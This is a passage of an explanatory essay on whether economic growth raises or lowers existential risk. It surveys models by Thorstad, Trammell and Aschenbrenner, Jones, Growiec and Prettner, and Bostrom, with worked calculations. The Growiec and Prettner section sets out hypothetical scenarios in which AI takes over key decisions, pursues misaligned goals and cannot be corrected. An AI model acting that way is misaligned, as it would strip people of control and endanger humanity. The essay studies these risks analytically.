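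Wiblin answered that many people already promote growth, since they get paid for working hard or starting companies, but few get paid for preventing extinction. Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, argued in a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on reducing extinction risk. Safety is a global public good, so a country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit, and most of the people who would gain have not been born yet. This is a good reason to expect extra money for safety to achieve more than extra money for growth, but only if people know how to spend it. Cowen's difficulty is real for nuclear strategy but smaller for pandemic defences or safer warning systems, where people know what to build.

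### When high risk makes safety worth less

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who argue for safety can weaken their case by stressing, as they often do, how dangerous the present is. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries on average, compared with nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

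Suppose that existential risk is the same every century, and that people cut this century's risk by a tenth but leave later risks unchanged. If the risk is 20 percent, they gain two percentage points of survival, and surviving this century is worth five centuries, counting this one. The gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2 percent, they gain only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain no more than one century. A civilization that faces high risk every century gains little from escaping one danger, because another is likely to destroy it soon.

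Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions one at a time. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century, while cutting a 0.2 percent risk by a tenth is worth 50 such centuries. If people could cut the 20 percent risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain would be only five ninths of the present century's value.

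His result refutes the claim that reducing risk always has astronomical value, but it leaves a more modest case intact. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent would be worth a tenth of a century, or ten years of welfare for all of humanity, so it could still justify a delay of several years. Cowen's horizon, which averages 750 years, fits the model closely because it implies a risk of about 12.5 percent per century and a future worth seven centuries.

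Reducing existential risk again has astronomical value if the danger is temporary, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. If the risk is 20 percent per century during the perilous period and 0.1 percent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, adds an expected 20 centuries if the period ends with this century, about eight if it lasts five centuries, and only 0.4 if it lasts twenty. The strongest form of the safety-first view therefore requires believing that risk is high now but will soon fall sharply and stay low.

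Thorstad finds little support for that combination. Cowen expects the opposite, and told Wiblin that the annual risk of extinction was not rising in 2018 but would rise over the next century. People who believe in a time of perils need a reason to think the danger will pass, and Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft offers one. In it, risk rises and then falls because richer societies become willing to spend more on safety. If he is right, growth helps end the danger.

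## The case that growth lowers existential risk

*Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner first circulated as a draft in September 2019, examines what happens to existential risk when impatient people decide how to use the world's resources and nobody takes special care of the distant future. The draft finds that faster growth makes the near future more dangerous but improves humanity's chances in the long run. Aschenbrenner (2020) kept that conclusion in a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

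Philip Trammell, an economist at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab who works with Charles Jones, became a coauthor for the 2024 version, which has a new and simpler model. He and his coauthor rewrote the paper again in December 2025, and Gan cites a further version from 2026.

Cowen has contributed to this work mostly by publicizing it on Marginal Revolution. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner thank him for comments but credit Danny Bressler, Lennart Stern and Michael Wiebe with suggesting the idea. They cite Cowen's 1992 paper with Parfit on discounting but not *Stubborn Attachments*. Cowen's readers can use the models to defend his argument, but the models don't depend on it.

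### Consumption and safety in the 2019 draft

The economy in Aschenbrenner's draft has two sectors. One makes consumption goods and the other makes safety goods, which include anything that lowers the risk of catastrophe, such as treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons or protective equipment in laboratories. Each sector employs workers to produce the goods and scientists to find better ways to produce them.

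The hazard rate rises with total consumption and falls with total safety goods. Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of amounts per person because the chance that an engineered virus escapes depends on how much dangerous biotechnology exists, regardless of how many people share it.

Suppose 1 percent more consumption raises the hazard rate by 0.6 percent, while 1 percent more safety goods lowers it by 0.5 percent. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year and always spends the same share on safety, the hazard rate rises by about 0.3 percent a year forever, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If consumption instead raises the hazard rate by 0.5 percent and safety goods lower it by 0.6 percent, the hazard rate falls by about 0.3 percent a year. If it starts at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving forever is about 72 percent.

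Aschenbrenner calls the difference between the two strengths the scale effect. When it is negative, growth makes the world safer even if nobody changes their priorities. He focuses more on the case where it is positive but moderate, so that a bigger economy is more dangerous unless people shift resources towards safety. They do, because as people consume more, another purchase matters less to them compared with staying alive. This happens at any discount rate, so it doesn't depend on people caring about the distant future. But if the scale effect is too large and new ideas quickly become harder to find, he concludes that nothing prevents an eventual catastrophe.

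*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contrasts Aschenbrenner's model with an earlier one by Jones (2016). In Jones's model, growth is not harmful, but it draws inventors away from safety work. In Aschenbrenner's, a larger economy is more dangerous each year, but faster growth can still be right because people spend fewer years in danger before they are rich enough to put safety first.

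### Passing through danger quickly

In the first argument of the 2024 version, which doesn't involve spending, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A level may be dangerous because many people can engineer pathogens, or safer because doctors can detect new diseases early and make vaccines fast. This is state risk, which accumulates the longer people stay at each level.

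Suppose a civilization has to pass through two dangerous stages before it is safe. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year in the first stage and 0.3 percent in the second, and at normal speed each stage lasts 50 years. The table shows the chance that the civilization has survived after various periods.

| Speed | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.1% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
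| Twice as fast | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Half as fast | 95.1% | 90.5% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Stops for good in the first stage | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0 |

The fast civilization does worst over the first 50 years, because it reaches the more dangerous stage after only 25. People living through those years would have good reason to think speed was making things worse. But the fast civilization ends up with the best odds of survival, because it spends half as long in each stage. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that it is concern for the short term that can justify slowing down.

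The general rule uses the same arithmetic. If A is the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances, then:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

The risk from each small step in technology is the hazard rate at that level multiplied by the time the step takes, so faster progress lowers the risk. A sudden, lasting jump ahead removes the risk of the skipped levels altogether. If technology instead rose for a few years and then fell back to its old path, people would face the dangers of the higher level and still have to pass through the levels in between.

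Returning to an earlier stage of development would be more dangerous than it looks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and dangerous biology again. Gan similarly argues that slowing AI development spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which leaves more time for the models already in use to cause a disaster.

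In the bottom row of the table, permanent stagnation at a positive hazard rate makes catastrophe certain, but only over an unlimited future. A stagnant civilization would last 1,000 years on average at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, and 100,000 years at 0.001 percent. Stopping at a nearly safe level of technology could therefore give people a much longer future than continuing through dangerous levels, unless they had good reason to expect safety afterward.

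Faster growth doesn't always change the odds of catastrophe. If the hazard rate never falls far enough to keep the cumulative risk finite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. If each new level of development is also more dangerous than the last, the acceleration makes catastrophe come sooner, a loss Ord compares to hearing one song fewer.

A permanent acceleration can do more. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows by the same amount every year, the hazard rate falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, which is too slow for civilization to survive indefinitely. If technology grows with the square of time, the hazard rate falls fast enough to give civilization a chance of doing so.

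This argument doesn't explain why later technology should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if progress has made the world more dangerous so far, someone who relied on this argument alone would be speeding up progress on "blind hope". The result also requires every technology to speed up together, since speeding up only the dangerous ones can raise the risk.

### A planner who can pay for safety

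To give a reason for the hope, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. The planner can ban risky ways of producing things or pay for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is then:

hazard = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

The table explains the symbols and two more that describe the planner's preferences, and gives the values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation.

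| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Level of technology, measured as the most that people could consume | 2 at the start, growing 2 percent a year |
| x | Share of that amount that people actually consume | Between 0 and 1; the planner chooses it |
| α | Percentage rise in the hazard rate for each 1 percent rise in A | 1 |
| β | Percentage fall in the hazard rate for each 1 percent fall in x | 2 |
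| δ̄ | Overall scale of the danger | 0.00012 |
| γ | Curvature of utility | 1.5 |
| ρ | Discount rate | 2 percent a year |

If the planner does nothing, x stays at 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology forever. The model therefore starts from the pessimistic view that every invention is dangerous on balance. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than α, so the hazard rate would fall if people held their consumption fixed and put every further gain into safety. With the values in the table, doubling technology under these conditions would halve the hazard rate.

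The argument depends on β being greater than α. If β were equal to α or smaller, people could not lower the hazard rate while keeping their consumption steady. They could avoid an eventual catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization. Neither speeding up nor slowing down growth could help in that case.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. People are still fairly poor, so an extra purchase matters a lot to them. The hazard rate is only 0.024 percent a year, so cutting it by a given percentage brings little benefit. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety.

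By 2024, the simulation's present, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent, but the planner still spends nothing. With the values in the table, the whole future is worth about 70 units of welfare at that date. Giving up 1 percent of consumption for a year would reduce welfare by about 0.0033 units. It would also lower the hazard rate by 2 percent, a gain of about 0.0015 units, which is less than half the loss.

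As people get richer, the welfare lost by giving up consumption falls relative to the benefit of reducing the danger, and around 2049 the two become equal. People then consume about 65 percent more than in 2024, so giving up 1 percent of their consumption lowers their welfare less. The danger has also grown by 65 percent, so the same effort removes more of it. From then on, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard rate peaks at about 0.18 percent and starts to fall.

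This rise and fall is called the existential risk Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain it by saying that "safety is a luxury." The name comes from an older idea that pollution may get worse as countries industrialize and better once they can afford clean air.

The sudden switch from no safety spending to a lot of it comes from the particular formula. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a variant in which spending begins early, while the hazard rate is still rising. This variant fits the last century better, and its long-run results are the same.

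The curve gives the time of perils hypothesis the kind of support that Thorstad had found missing. He criticized an earlier draft of the paper, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model withstands his criticism. They still have to assume that someone acts like the planner. Growiec and Prettner restate the result with the condition that nothing, such as a failure to coordinate, keeps people from paying for safety.

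### Why survival requires γ above 1

Once the planner starts spending on safety, the best policy balances two quantities:

C^(1−γ) = β · hazard · v

C is consumption and v is the value of the future. The left side is the welfare people gain when consumption rises by a given percentage, and the right side is the welfare they lose because the same percentage rise in x makes catastrophe more likely. The hazard rate must therefore follow C^(1−γ)/v.

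When γ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, so v eventually stops rising. C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking as people get richer, and the hazard rate has to shrink with it. Because the hazard rate falls exponentially, its sum over time is finite, so civilization has a chance of surviving forever.

When γ is exactly 1, the left side stays constant while v grows steadily. The hazard rate then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of years, which is too slow for long-term survival.

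When γ is below 1, both sides grow at the same rate as people get richer, and the hazard rate settles at a constant level. With γ at 0.5 and the other values as in the table, that level is 0.5 percent a year. Civilization would then last about 200 more years on average, compared with 1,000 if growth had stopped while the hazard rate was at today's 0.1 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that growth can shorten civilization's life expectancy in this way.

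In the simulation, with γ at 1.5, a year of life in 2024 is worth about four times a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the starting level of technology to match research that puts this ratio at about five in the United States. After another century of 2 percent growth in consumption, a year of life would be worth about 14 times a year's consumption. With γ at 0.5, it could never be worth more than twice a year's consumption, however rich people became, so they would never give up much consumption for safety.

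Most macroeconomic estimates of γ are above 1, which supports the hopeful case, but they may not hold for people many times richer than anyone alive.

The argument that growth leads to safety is also in tension with Cowen's pluralism. It works best for people who will one day have nearly enough. But Cowen expects wealth to bring discovery, art and freedom, and if these keep adding value without limit, the total value of wealth may have no ceiling. A planner who shared that view would keep accepting danger for the sake of more growth. Cowen can avoid the problem if he thinks these gains will level off too, as his guess that life might become about twice as good implies, but then further growth matters less.

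### What the simulation implies for speed

In the simulation, civilization has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from 2024 onwards, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.43. Less than a tenth of that comes before the hazard rate peaks in 2049. The rest comes afterwards, because in the long run the rate falls by only about 0.4 percent a year and so takes more than 170 years to halve.

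Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology jumps ahead ten years overnight, which lets people consume 22 percent more. The world skips the decade after 2024, when the hazard rate would have been a little above 0.1 percent a year, so the cumulative risk falls by about 0.011. The chance of survival rises from about 65 percent to about 65.7 percent.

Bringing inventions forward by ten years would raise the chance of survival only slightly. Halving the hazard rate for about 18 years would do as much, without any acceleration. If the acceleration carried a one-time extinction risk of 1.1 percent, that would cancel the gain. Cowen's forecast for AI, an extra half a percentage point of growth, would raise the chance of survival by about 0.4 percentage points if it lasted 20 years. The 5 percent risk that Aschenbrenner attached to AI in 2023 would lower it by more than three percentage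 points.

A short halt in technological progress would lower the chance of survival by about as much as a short leap would raise it. Ten years without any progress would lower it by roughly 0.7 percentage points. If progress stopped for a century and then resumed, the chance of survival would fall from 65 to about 59 percent.

Growth that slows without stopping can do more damage, because safety spending then rises too slowly. If technology grew as a power of time instead of by a steady percentage, the power would have to be greater than 5 for civilization to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Growth by the same amount each year, a power of 1, would be far too slow.

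Trammell and Aschenbrenner present the simulation as an illustration. They chose α, β and δ̄ partly so that the hazard rate would peak around the hundredth year and the curve would be easy to see. They took today's hazard rate from Stern. A higher rate would make it more valuable to reach each level of technology ten years sooner. At 1 percent a year, skipping a decade would remove about ten times as much risk, provided that technology in general was the source of that risk.

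The simulation's weakest assumption is probably that β is 2. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. From this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β is at least about 87 for the first small sacrifices. If β were anywhere near that high, the planner would have started paying for safety long before 2024. But long-run survival depends on what safety costs in the distant future, when the cheap measures will be gone, and the estimate is little help in predicting that.

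### Patience and growth

Cowen wants faster growth and a discount rate near zero, and in this model either one leads the planner to spend more on safety. Richer people give up consumption more easily, and more patient people care more about the future they would lose in a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the two effects by asking whether multiplying technology by some factor improves survival more than dividing the discount rate by the same factor.

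Once safety spending is well under way, growth lowers the hazard rate more than a lower discount rate does only if γ is above 2 + α/(β − α), which is 3 with the simulation's values. If γ is 1.5, doubling the level of technology would lower the hazard rate by about 13 percent in every later year, while halving the discount rate would lower it by about 43 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that the effects are still comparable in size, so even a temporary stagnation could do as much harm as a lasting decline in people's concern for the future.

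The planner in the simulation discounts welfare at 2 percent a year, which Cowen would reject. At Stern's rate of 0.1 percent, all else equal, the planner would already be giving up about 60 percent of potential consumption for safety, rather than waiting until 2049, and the hazard rate would be less than a fifth of its present level. The exact share comes from a very simple formula and is no guide to policy. But if the model is even roughly right, someone who accepts Cowen's view of the future should want far more spending on safety now, as well as faster growth later.

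Even the less patient planner eventually holds consumption well below what technology allows. In the simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year in the long run, but consumption grows by only 0.8 percent because most of the gains go to safety. A century after the turning point, people consume less than a third of what they could. With some other hazard formulas, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the best policy is to stop consumption growth entirely while technology keeps advancing. They say that calls for an "end to growth" may be compatible with their model. Cowen could accept such a future as sustainable growth only if Wealth Plus gave safety a high value in its own right.

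### The safest rate of growth

In the 2024 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that acceleration typically raises risk only when policy fails badly or when acceleration contributes to the danger directly. In the December 2025 version, they instead ask which rate of technological growth minimizes cumulative risk, and answer that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and the chance of survival.

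The abstract emphasizes a weakness in earlier research, much of which compares growth with a stagnant world that is perfectly safe. If any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is dangerous too. Growth can then lower the risk by bringing technological solutions sooner and making people willing to pay more for safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more careful claim than "growth leads to safety". In a passage quoted in Web Smith's 2PM essay *Strategy*, they explain that faster growth can increase the danger from developing new technology, because running many experiments at once may be riskier than running them one after another. The safest growth rate may therefore be finite, but it is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

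Smith concludes that people escape risk through faster growth and should express caution "not in braking". This doesn't follow, because slowing growth would reduce risk if the world is already growing faster than the safest rate. The 2024 simulation can't show whether the world is above or below that rate, because it leaves out the danger of developing new technology, so faster growth is always safer in it.

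In Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis drew a similar lesson from the 2024 version. He compared progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs. If making AI safe takes ten steps, he reasoned, people are better off taking them in five years than in 20. He suggested that slowing AI might be "the biggest risk of all". The comparison works if the danger lies in standing on each rung, but not if people are more likely to slip when they climb fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also covers a general acceleration, not one in AI alone.

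In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh read the 2026 version more cautiously. He thought the useful question was how the composition and governance of growth affect safety, not whether growth in the abstract is good or bad for survival.

### What the argument allows regulators to do

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their 2024 result "is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies". One of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is by bringing about severe regulation sooner. They mention the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto attacked calls for heavy AI regulation, and say that if regulation should never become severe, it is not for any reason in their paper.

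They favour safety measures that target particular dangers and do little to slow general progress. Their model also gives a rough estimate of how much risk a measure that slows all technology must remove to be worthwhile. Delaying all technology by one year means one more year at today's hazard rate, so at 0.1 percent the delay adds about one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. A safety rule that caused such a delay would still improve the odds of survival if it removed more risk than that. If today's hazard rate were 0.2 percent, the rule would have to remove more than about one chance in 500. A rule that slowed only AI would hold back less technology, including less of the technology that defends against other dangers, so it would usually have to remove less risk to be worthwhile.

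## The case for weighing AI's benefits against its risk of extinction

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how growth in general affects the odds of survival. Other economists ask how large a risk of human extinction from AI would be worth taking for much faster growth. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has given the best-known answer, which depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. He had studied that question before AI became the main worry.

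### Why safety gains value as people get richer

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) considered both technologies that save lives, such as vaccines, and technologies that threaten them, such as nuclear power. He found that under standard assumptions about preferences, the value of life may rise faster than consumption. In that case, a rich society should put more of its effort into safety, and its best rate of consumption growth may be well below the rate it could achieve, in some cases zero. Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution covered the paper in *Will all of economic growth be absorbed into life extension?* (2016).

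Aschenbrenner later applied the same mechanism to existential risk. As people get richer, they gain less from another purchase and more from another year of life. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. What people in the United States will pay to avoid small risks of death implies that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. If γ, the curvature of utility, is 2, doubling everyone's consumption raises this figure to 13 and makes a year of life worth about $1 million. If γ is 1, the figure rises only to 6.7.

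### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones applied this idea to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which he first circulated as a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year for as long as people run it, but each year of running it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. People choose how many years to run it. If they survive, they then switch it off, and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

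Write g for the growth rate, δ for the yearly risk and v(c) for the value of a year of life at consumption c, measured in years of consumption. People should keep AI running as long as:

g ≥ δ · v(c)

The left side is the benefit of running AI for one more year, a 10 percent rise in consumption, and the right side is the harm, a 1 percent chance of losing lives worth v(c) years of consumption per year lived. People should therefore stop running AI when a year of life is worth g/δ = 10 years of consumption. This value starts at 6, and how long it takes to reach 10 depends on γ. The table gives Jones's results, plus a row for γ = 1.5 calculated from the same formula.

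| γ | Consumption when people stop | Years of running AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 times | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, a feature from Stanford's economic policy institute, describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose results surprised Jones. He found that the answer is very sensitive to the yearly risk. Above about 1.7 percent a year, people should never switch AI on, whatever γ is. At 2 percent, for example, g/δ is 5, below the threshold of 6. Jones calls his two values for the risk "completely made up", and nobody can tell 1 percent from 2 percent for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

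He points out that rich and poor people will disagree. With γ = 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, the average American should refuse to run AI. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption, and by the same formula would run AI for about five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction. But the risk of extinction can't be limited to the people who accept it, so one group's choice applies to everyone.

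The discount rate and the size of the population do not affect the result of this first model, because growth and danger both apply in the same proportion to every later year. The model also leaves out how quickly people develop AI and includes only how much they use it.

### A single gamble, worked by hand

In Jones's second model, people face the entire extinction risk on the day they adopt AI. If they survive, consumption grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. For example, if γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, so a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year after allowing for births and adds 1 percent for the death rate, for a total of 2 percent.

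- Without AI, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI, it is worth 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.

The first term is the value of living at the ceiling forever, and the second subtracts the shortfall before people reach it. AI makes the future about 5 percent more valuable, so people should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. On the same assumptions, Cowen's forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to growth would justify a risk of only about 0.8 percent.

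Jones then supposes that AI causes a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite overnight. This removes the shortfall and makes the future worth 350, but the acceptable risk rises only to 7.1 percent. Unlimited wealth is worth only slightly more than 10 percent growth to people who are already fairly close to the ceiling. If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

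His results change most when AI also lengthens lives. If medical advances halve the death rate to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the future with AI is worth 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10), or about 458. The acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. The table shows the highest acceptable risk for each combination, again with an added row for γ = 1.5.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity and half the death rate |
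|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Jones explains the jump by saying that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". Extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more, but in his model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year, apart from the discount for coming later. With γ at 2, halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a 26 percent risk of extinction, so for anyone with a γ of 2 or more, nearly all of the case for accepting a large risk from AI rests on its medical benefits.

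That makes the medical assumption very important, but Jones supports it only with the general point that an AI able to speed up growth so much would surely speed up medicine too. His argument would still work if AI saved lives gradually. However, the 29 percent figure comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever, and a society could also wait. If a ten-year delay would remove the danger completely, then on the same assumptions the delay is worth it when the risk is above 5.8 percent. A society should therefore wait ten years to avoid a 6 percent risk, even if it should accept a 29 percent risk when this is its only chance to have AI.

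Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk is still falling. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, which summarizes and extends Jones's analysis for effective altruists, allows for pausing to make AI safer. Houlden originally found no cases in which a pause was the best choice, but he found some after correcting an error in his code in August 2025.

### Growiec and Prettner's takeover scenarios

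Jones takes the risk as a given number. Growiec and Prettner break it into steps. Their subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They ask whether it arrives, whether it takes over the most important decisions, whether its goals conflict with human welfare, and whether people can still correct it if its goals go wrong later. Writing p₁ to p₄ for the chances of arrival, takeover, misaligned goals and an AI that nobody can correct, they get:

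p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every chance is set at 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. They call this case "radically agnostic", which is close to the phrase Cowen used in 2023 to argue against worrying. This case is no more neutral a starting point than Alexander's 50 percent rule, since leaving out the last step would lower the total to 12.5 percent.

They describe several ways a takeover could end badly. The AI might not care about people at all. Its goals might leave out something people need, such as fresh water, or include something that kills them. Its economy might have side effects that build up unnoticed. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

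In their framework, the benefits come only with an AI takeover. As long as people make the important decisions, they hold the economy back, and growth stays at about 1.75 percent a year. After a takeover, it could reach 20 to 30 percent. This assumption rules out the outcome many developers hope for, in which AI brings very fast growth while people stay in charge.

Growiec and Prettner's central case has γ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent after a takeover. They find that people should build transformative AI in the following circumstances:

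- If extinction is certain but comes later, only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover.
- If the only danger is immediate, only if its probability is below 0.28 percent.
- If an AI with good goals may go wrong 50 years later, only if the chance of that is below about 1.2 percent. This assumes an immediate risk of 0.003 percent.
- If the danger keeps mounting as consumption rises, never.

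The highest acceptable immediate risk rises from 0.28 percent to 45 percent if γ is 1, and falls to about 0.001 percent if γ is 2.

The figure for γ = 1 is in the same range as Jones's, but the others are far lower than his. Most of the gap comes from the value each model gives a year of life today. Jones fixes this at six years' consumption for every γ. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Working backwards from their results, today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption when γ is 1.5. People that rich have almost nothing left to gain from growth. If a year of life were worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model, their central case would allow a risk of about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is weak evidence about what people would accept, because Americans'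 choices about small risks of death imply a value far below 430 years' consumption.

But those choices may not be a good guide to extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that γ mainly describes how people spread their consumption over time, and may not describe their attitude to the end of humanity. Jones also notes that many people consider a 10 percent chance that everyone dies much worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. His calculations treat the two as equivalent, and counting the first as worse would lower all his cutoffs.

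Patience can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on γ. With γ at 1 and growth at 30 percent, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 88 percent, because growth keeps adding value forever and patient people care more about the later gains. With γ at 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. Utility has a ceiling in this case, so AI mostly brings forward a level of welfare that people would have reached anyway, and patient people mind the wait less. In Growiec and Prettner's figures, patience consistently makes people more willing to accept an immediate risk only when γ is 1 or less, though they write as if it always did.

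They also argue that the people who decide may be far less cautious than these calculations imply. A handful of company heads and political leaders will probably make the choice, and such people tend to be unusually comfortable with risk. Growiec and Prettner think a γ of 1 or below describes these leaders better than it describes the public.

### Bostrom's case for the people now alive

The strongest argument for accepting a high risk comes from Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people who are alive today. The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. In 2003, Bostrom had argued that a utilitarian should put reducing existential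 risk far ahead of speed.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

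The 97 percent figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, not a risk that Bostrom proposes to take. It also assumes that a year of life a thousand years away is worth as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 more years are worth about 33 years and 40 more years about 18, so the break-even risk falls to about 44 percent.

Waiting can make superintelligence safer, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. The table gives some of his undiscounted results from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online.

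| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the entry for a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, waiting a year removes about two percentage points of risk. Waiting also carries a 2.5 percent chance of dying before launch, but this matters only if the launch would have gone well, so the expected loss is slightly below two points. The gain and loss are nearly equal, and waiting stops being worthwhile after eight months, when the risk is about 19 percent. If safety work halved the risk every year, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk was about 3 percent.

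Gan notes that this condition also appears in an earlier model by Binder, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. But Binder was concerned with humanity's survival and weighed the danger of AI against the background risk of extinction, not against people's ordinary chance of dying. If Bostrom's example used Stern's 0.1 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent, people would launch only once the risk was below 1 percent, after about 29 years. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also worried that selfish actors should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner.

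Bostrom finds that a discount rate of 3 percent lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, the wait disappears, even with discounting. People may also value each extra year less when they already have many to come. Using a mild curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics, Bostrom gets a wait of 1.1 years. That curvature applies to years of life, not consumption, so γ, which is so important for Jones, hardly matters here.

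He then separates the time before AGI exists from the time between building it and deploying it. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can only study weaker systems. Afterwards they can test AGI itself and use it to help with the work, so he expects a burst of progress that lasts for weeks or months and then fades over a few years. In most of his scenarios the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Sometimes it is better to speed up the first stage to reach the second sooner.

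In another version, people don't know how dangerous the system is. They start by giving equal weight to seven risk levels between 1 and 99 percent, and run a new safety test each time research cuts the risk by a fifth. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This is one of the paper's more useful results for a regulator, because no one has to choose a launch date in advance. But as Bostrom says, the policy works only if decision-makers are willing to stop after a failed test.

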